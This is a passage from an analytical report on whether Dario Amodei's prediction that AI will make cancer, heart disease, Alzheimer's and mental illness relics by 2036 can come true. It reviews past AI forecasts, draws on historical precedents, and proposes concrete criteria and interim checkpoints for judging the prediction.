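| When AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

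The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the one about the equations for flowing fluids, 28 years ahead of the researchers' median date. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", and used almost the same words in November about curing mental illness. Marcus may be right this time, but his confidence is weak evidence.

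Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and Todd thought they had overshot only a little. He suggested as a rule of thumb that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months. If the rule applied to a ten-year forecast, the four diseases would become relics between 2036 and 2056. That is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the rule on forecasts longer than a few years, or on medicine.

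Other scorers found more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the typical forecast in one survey was close on most benchmarks. For example, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, forecasters again guessed too low, by 20 percentage points. People who answer such surveys probably follow AI closely, which may be why they did better than Todd's superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that both the experts and the superforecasters on its panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months.

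The boldest AI forecasts have tended to predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, counts only one of five settled predictions as correct. But it selects the most prominent public predictions, and five are too few to support a general conclusion.

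### Amodei's own record

Amodei's best-known missed forecast is about programming. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in 12 months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". That spring, the heads of Google and Microsoft said AI was writing roughly 30% of the code at their companies. In October, Amodei said the 90% forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with.

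AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed. That seems right, because Amodei had not limited it to Anthropic and a few customers. He was right about the direction, though, and may have been only a year or so early for the leading AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though the update warns that employees probably overestimate the speedup.

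AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October study in which AI agents helped programmers write more code without finishing more products, because people still had to review all the code. So even if a forecast about how much code AI writes is correct, we can't infer from it how much more useful software people get.

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The fastest version of this warning, with mass job losses by May 2026, did not come true, but he said "could" and the period does not end until May 2030, so it is too early to score the warning as a whole. In October 2026 Todd saw no large effect on employment. Economists at Stanford had found an early sign of one in 2025, when they estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%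 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones. Other economists attribute the fall to higher interest rates and to companies hiring too many people after the pandemic.

His forecasts of powerful AI are also unresolved. In February 2025, he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The following month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". Powerful AI has probably not arrived yet. Anthropic's forecast has only a few months left, and Amodei's latest date is four years away.

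Amodei has also been right. In a podcast interview in August 2023, he said he thought that within two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. By 2025 most users of the best chatbots would have said it did. Amodei has been good at predicting which abilities AI would gain, though he has sometimes expected them too early. His prediction about disease depends on what those abilities lead to in the wider world, and he has no comparable record of predicting that.

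### From software to medicine

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. He was partly right, since AI became very good at reading many kinds of scans. But it has changed hospitals more slowly than he predicted. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and hospitals still compete to hire them.

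Software developers get results much faster than medical researchers, and their products also spread faster. A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, while health systems have to diagnose and treat patients individually. Todd's examples mostly measure what AI can do or how much people pay for it. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

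DNA sequencing is a useful test of how much medicine speeds up when a research tool becomes much faster. Reading one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. When scientists announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Sequencing has since helped doctors choose drugs for many patients. But over the two decades in which it became so much cheaper, the annual decline in the US cancer death rate grew only from 1.4% to 2.3%, mostly because fewer people died of lung cancer.

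Amodei could reply that sequencing produced data faster than people could understand it, and that powerful AI would supply the understanding. This is the best reason to think his prediction might fare better than earlier ones. The campaigns of 1971, 2003 and 2012 added money, laboratories and scientists, but they could not add millions of expert researchers who work day and night. The cures failed to arrive largely because nobody knew enough about the diseases, and Amodei expects AI to provide that knowledge. AI researchers were also wrong by decades about mathematics, so doctors could be making the same mistake about biology.

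A sudden breakthrough in knowledge would make the history of missed deadlines much less relevant, but new drugs would still need years of trials. Suppose AI explained the cause of Alzheimer's disease at the end of 2030, and researchers took only a year to develop a drug ready for human testing. With seven years of trials and a year of review, regulators would approve the drug at the end of 2039, three years after Amodei's deadline.

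## What would count as the prediction coming true?

On the most natural reading, the prediction comes true if new cases of and deaths from all four groups of diseases fall by about 95% before 10 November 2036. Amodei did not set that test or specify a place, measure or source of data. If nobody settles those details before 2036, his supporters and critics can each choose the definition that suits them.

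### The world or the United States?

Smallpox shows how much the choice of place matters. The United States had its last outbreak in 1949. In 1967 the disease was a relic to most Americans, but it was still killing perhaps 2 million people a year elsewhere. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that whether infectious disease disappears worldwide or only "in some places" depends on poverty and inequality.

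He named no country in the video, so the most literal reading is that he meant the whole world. But many countries don't record the cause of most deaths. Researchers fill the gaps with models that partly extend past trends, and these could miss a sudden fall. The United States has much better records, which could show that the prediction had failed, but not that it had come true worldwide. If cancer deaths worldwide fell by 95%, about 520,000 people would still die of cancer each year, fewer than die of it in the United States alone today. The prediction therefore can't be true of the world if the American death rate has hardly changed.

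### Five possible meanings

The table lists five things Amodei could have meant, from the strictest to the loosest. The numbers of deaths assume today's American population.

| Meaning | What it would mean for cancer in the United States | A disease that has got this far |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | Nobody develops cancer | Smallpox, since 1977 |
| New cases and deaths down 95% | About 31,000 deaths a year | Diphtheria in rich countries |
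| Deaths halved | About 310,000 deaths a year | Heart disease in the United States, allowing for age |
| Effective treatment approved for most patients | Approved drugs can cure or permanently control most cancers | Hepatitis C |
| Scientific problem solved | Researchers know how to cure most cancers, but few patients have had the treatment | Sickle-cell disease |

The prediction could come true even if some people still developed cancer or Alzheimer's. The smallpox virus lived only in people, so health workers could end the disease by stopping it from spreading. But cancer begins with mutations in a person's own cells, and some people would develop it however good medicine became. Amodei's comparisons also suggest this looser standard. Besides smallpox, his essay mentions scurvy and bubonic plague, and both still occur. The United States has about seven cases of plague a year.

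Halving deaths from cancer and Alzheimer's would be too weak a standard. The American death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970, but people still don't consider the disease a relic of the past.

The two loosest meanings are closer to how drug researchers often describe success. Milken Institute's *What Will Success Against Cancer Look Like in 2035* (2026) is the transcript of a panel on that question. Jay Bradner, who runs research at the drug company Amgen, hoped that within ten years scientists would be able to target all the "undruggable" cancer proteins with drugs. Some of these proteins have no pocket for a drug to fit into, so chemists design "molecular glues" that disable the target by sticking it to another protein, much as daraxonrasib does. That would be a great achievement, but cancer could still be killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year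 when scientists reached Bradner's goal.

The remaining standard is a 95% fall, which Amodei in 2024 thought possible for cancer. He didn't apply the figure to the other three, but in the video he promised the same outcome for all four, so it is fair to hold them to the same standard. That standard is lenient, because after a 95% fall cancer would still kill almost two-thirds as many Americans as suicide does now.

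### Smallpox and hepatitis C

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred 181 years later. Most of that time passed before countries organized a worldwide campaign with a vaccine that could survive tropical heat. Even with a good vaccine, the campaign took almost 11 years, which is longer than Amodei allows for discovery, testing and treatment together. The World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980, because its teams first had to search for hidden cases.

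Judged by drug approvals, medicine solved hepatitis C in 2014, when the disease became curable, but it is still far from being a relic. The World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people had the virus in 2022 and that about 240,000 died of it that year, mostly from liver cancer or severe scarring of the liver. Only about one in five infected people had received the cure. Many of the others did not know they were infected, and some people get treatment too late to save their liver.

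Egypt did much better. About 10% of its population was once infected, one of the highest rates in the world. The government tested tens of millions of people and treated more than 4 million with cheap pills from local factories. According to the World Health Organization, the infection rate fell to 0.38% in just over a decade, so a disease can almost disappear from a country in about the time Amodei allows. But Egypt started with a simple blood test and pills that already worked. Doctors have nothing comparable for most cancers, Alzheimer's disease or mental illness.

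Experts expect other treatable diseases to decline more slowly. In a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert forecast that tuberculosis, HIV and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, and 1.65 million if it advances slowly. About 2.5 million people died of them in 2023, so even the forecast for rapid AI is a fall of only 80% in 27 years. Many experts blamed poverty and weak health systems, and doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Several thought AI could also reduce deaths by making poor countries richer.

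### How fast would deaths have to fall?

If a death rate falls by the same fraction, r, every year and is down 95% after ten years, then:

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05

The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.74, so r is about 0.26, which gives the 26% a year mentioned earlier.

Cancer killed 139.4 of every 100,000 people in the United States in 2024, after adjusting for age, down from 141.8 the year before, according to the latest final figures (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, 2026). The rate fell by an average of 1.5% a year over the decade to 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *2026 Cancer Facts and Figures* (2026). The table shows where three paths from the 2024 rate would lead.

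| Annual fall | Deaths per 100,000 after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (recent pace) | 137 | 129 | 120 |
| 6.7% (enough to halve the rate) | 130 | 99 | 70 |
| 26% (enough for a 95% fall) | 103 | 31 | 7 |

At the recent pace, the cancer death rate would be 14% lower after a decade. To fall 95% in that time, dropping by the same percentage each year, it would have to fall by 36 deaths per 100,000 in the first year, about 15 times the actual drop in 2024.

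Nobody expects that to happen in 2027, because no treatment about to reach patients is nearly powerful enough. Each year of delay makes the required decline steeper. If the rate kept falling by 1.5% a year for five years while researchers developed new treatments, it would then have to fall by about 44% a year for the remaining five.

### Problems with counting

More than 18 million living Americans have had a cancer diagnosis, and that number grows when treatment improves. New cases and deaths are better measures of success, though both are also flawed.

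Deaths have to be adjusted for age. American cancer deaths rose from 613,352 in 2023 to 619,876 in 2024, although the age-adjusted rate fell. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 622,832 for 2025. But the adjustment does not remove the effect of one disease on another. A person saved from a heart attack at 75 by a new drug may develop Alzheimer's disease at 85, so success against heart disease could raise the adjusted death rate from Alzheimer's.

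Even the adjusted rates depend on how the government estimates the population. In the provisional 2025 figures, deaths among people aged 85 and over rose by about 1%, but their death rate fell by almost 8%, so the estimated number of people that age must have grown by about 9% in a single year. Much of that growth probably comes from a new estimation method, which Ahmad and colleagues list among the limitations of their figures. A fair test would have to use the same method for the first year and the last.

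The statistics also come out late. Final American death figures usually appear about 11 months after the year ends, so those for 2036 are due in late 2037. Cancer registries take longer, and the annual report that Siegel and colleagues published in January 2026 includes new cases only up to 2022. At that pace, the number of Americans who developed cancer in 2036 will be published in about January 2040.

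Doctors may also change what they count as a disease. If they began to diagnose Alzheimer's from a blood test in people with no symptoms, the number of cases would jump even if fewer people were losing their memory. Psychiatrists could reduce the number of people diagnosed with mental illness by narrowing its definition.

### What forecasters expect

No forecasting site appears to have a question about Amodei's November statement, and nobody seems to have made a public bet on it. Forecasting sites do have questions about individual diseases, but most have few participants.

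The closest forecasting question is *Will age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US go down*, on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. In June 2026, 27 forecasters put the chance of a fall of at least 50% before 2051 at 47%. That is fairly optimistic, because at the recent pace the rate would fall by only about 31% in 25 years. Amodei's version, a lasting 95% fall by 2036, would also satisfy the question, so forecasters who agree with the 47% must give it a lower chance. They presumably give it a much lower one, since it requires almost twice the fall in less than half the time.

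Other forecasts concern five-year survival, which is now 70% for all cancers combined. In Metaculus' *When will the average survival rate of all cancers exceed 75%?* (2018), the estimate was September 2030 when 93 people had answered, and by June 2026 it had moved to April 2031. In its *When will the average five-year survival rate of all cancers exceed 95%?* (2024), the estimate had moved from October 2053 to August 2056 by June 2026.

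People on Manifold, a site where users bet mainly with play money, are more hopeful. In June 2025 they put the chance of a cure for cancer before 2037 at 33%, according to a list in *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2028?*. Six months earlier it had been 23%, in *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2037?*. The rules require evidence from patients diagnosed at least 18 months before the deadline. In *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2026?*, one user pointed out that such rules are demanding because trials for many types of cancer, in four countries, would have to be enrolling patients well in advance.

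These probabilities are rough. In December 2024, users gave a cure before 2031 a 16% chance and a cure before 2032 only 11%. These figures can't both be right, because any cure that arrives before 2031 also arrives before 2032.

The Alzheimer's questions on Manifold mostly set easier tests than disappearance:

- In December 2025, users saw a 57% chance that by 2035 the FDA would approve a drug that slows the disease by at least half (*By 2035, will the FDA approve a drug*).
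- In June 2025, they also saw a 57% chance of an approved treatment by 2040 that halts decline in at least 75% of cases (*Will Alzheimer's be cured by 2040?*).
- In November 2025, they expected a cure for every stage of the disease in 2041, even though it "does not have to be widely available" to count (*When will Alzheimers be cured*).

These numbers come from very few traders, only eight on *By 2035, will the FDA approve a drug* and ten on *When will Alzheimers be cured*. It is also odd that two of the chances are the same, because although *Will Alzheimer's be cured by 2040?* allows five more years, halting the disease in most patients is far harder than slowing it by half. Even these optimists don't expect a full cure to exist until about five years after Amodei expects the disease to be gone.

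Metaculus users are more doubtful about partial reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state. In September 2026, they gave a therapy based on it a 15% chance of being approved to treat Alzheimer's disease before 2035 (*Will a partial reprogramming-based therapy receive regulatory approval for treating Alzheimer's disease*).

In *Prospects for Future Advances in Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), a panel of experts judged ten breakthroughs at least 70% likely by 2037, close to Amodei's deadline. The breakthroughs concerned identifying people at risk, reducing the risk and treating established disease. An earlier panel's forecasts, made in 2001, proved moderately accurate, so this optimism deserves some weight. But all ten breakthroughs could happen without ending the disease, and getting new treatments to patients will be difficult, according to the paper.

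David Schneider-Joseph, who defended the disputed amyloid hypothesis in a 2025 essay, made a public 12-year forecast about amyloid and Alzheimer's. The creator of *Will David Schneider-Joseph's bet about Beta Amyloids and Alzheimer's end up true* plans to wait the full 12 years before settling the question, whatever the interim results. Waiting the full decade would be sensible for Amodei's prediction too, because early trial results often mislead.

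Two forecasts deal with AI directly. In one, Manifold users in December 2025 gave a 55% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-developed cure for a major illness before 2030. *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* requires a complete cure that works in more than half of cases, for a condition that affects at least a million people and had no cure before. The 55% estimate looks far too high, because rentosertib may not win approval before 2030 and nobody has shown that it cures anyone.

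The other comes from the expert panel that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, whose organizers prefer specific, testable questions to vague claims about AI. In 2025 the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, in which AI develops new cures for cancer by itself, among other feats. That scenario requires only some new cures, so it could happen without cancer becoming rare.

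### Proposed rules

The rules below are this report's own proposal. Amodei has not agreed to them, and no forecasting site uses them. They apply to the United States in calendar year 2036, the period closest to the deadline that will have full statistics.

| Disease | Measure | Latest figure | Halved | Down 95% | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Deaths per 100,000 | 139.4 | 69.7 | 7.0 | National Vital Statistics System |
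| Cancer | New cases per 100,000 | About 445 | About 220 | About 22 | SEER, the National Cancer Institute's registry programme |
| Heart disease | Deaths per 100,000 | 157.6 | 78.8 | 7.9 | National Vital Statistics System |
| Alzheimer's disease | Deaths per 100,000 | 27.1 | 13.6 | 1.4 | National Vital Statistics System |
| Mental illness | Adults with any mental illness in the past year | About 23% | About 12% | About 1% | National Survey on Drug Use and Health |

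The death rates are the 2024 figures from Xu and colleagues, but the final baseline should use the 2026 figures once they are out. Only cancer has a line for new cases, because the country has no comparable national registry for the other three. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance* averages new cases over five years, which would hide much of a sudden fall, so the test should use the rate for 2036 alone.

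Two of the measures need a further check. Doctors sometimes record a death from Alzheimer's as unspecified dementia, so a fall in Alzheimer's deaths should not count if deaths from other dementias rise to match. The mental health survey leaves out people in psychiatric hospitals and prisons, and many who are homeless, so it misses some of the most seriously ill. The suicide rate should therefore also at least halve, from 13.7 per 100,000 to below 7, though this check is imperfect because many things besides illness affect suicide.

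The prediction is true only if every measure in the table falls by 95%. Each disease keeps its November 2026 definition. If an American source disappears, the Global Burden of Disease study replaces it. The creator of the Manifold question about curing Alzheimer's by 2040 had to address a similar problem by explaining what would happen if the FDA no longer existed.

A yes or no would ignore a lot of medical progress, so each disease also gets a score, which is its percentage fall divided by 95, limited to between 0 and 1. Cancer's score is the average of its two lines, and the overall score is the average for the four diseases. If both cancer lines and heart disease deaths fell by half, Alzheimer's deaths fell by 30%, and mental illness did not change, the overall score would be about 0.34. The prediction would be false, but US deaths would fall by more than 600,000 a year at today's population.

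Amodei could make his forecast easier to judge by attaching a probability to it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. If the prediction failed, he would score about 0.90 if he had said 95% and about 0.30 if he had said 55%.

### Checkpoints before 2036

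The prediction can be partly checked before 2036. These checkpoints are part of the same proposal and are based on how long drug trials usually take.

| By the end of | What should have happened | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Powerful AI exists, and several candidates meant to prevent or cure each of the four are in human trials | At the usual pace, later candidates would miss the deadline |
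| 2030 | Treatments that stopped or cured the disease in most phase 2 patients are in phase 3 for each of the four, including the five deadliest cancers | Phase 3 and review take about 4.6 years, which leaves 15 months to reach patients |
| 2033 | Death rates from cancer and heart disease in 2032 are at least 25% below those in 2026 | At its recent pace, the cancer rate would be only about 9% lower |

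The five deadliest cancers in the United States are lung, bowel, pancreatic, breast and prostate, which together cause about half of cancer deaths. A preventive drug would need a different test in 2030, such as a large fall in new cases among people taking it.

The 2033 checkpoint is lenient, because a death rate that had fallen by exactly 25% by 2032 would still have to halve in each of the next four years to be down 95% in 2036.

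Missing a checkpoint should lower confidence by a much larger factor than meeting one raises it. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 2% chance, and thinks the 2030 checkpoint has a 95% chance of being met if the prediction is going to come true and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, meeting the checkpoint would raise their estimate to about 9%, while missing it would cut it to about 0.1%.

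Betting markets may soon provide public odds on individual trials. *Kalshi Defends Plan to Bet on Lives of Cancer Patients* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in August that Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, planned to let users bet on whether drug trials will succeed. Years before any change in national death rates, such odds could show whether traders expect the drugs in phase 3 to work. The markets would also let people who learn trial results early profit from them, and many patients would understandably dislike strangers betting on their treatment.
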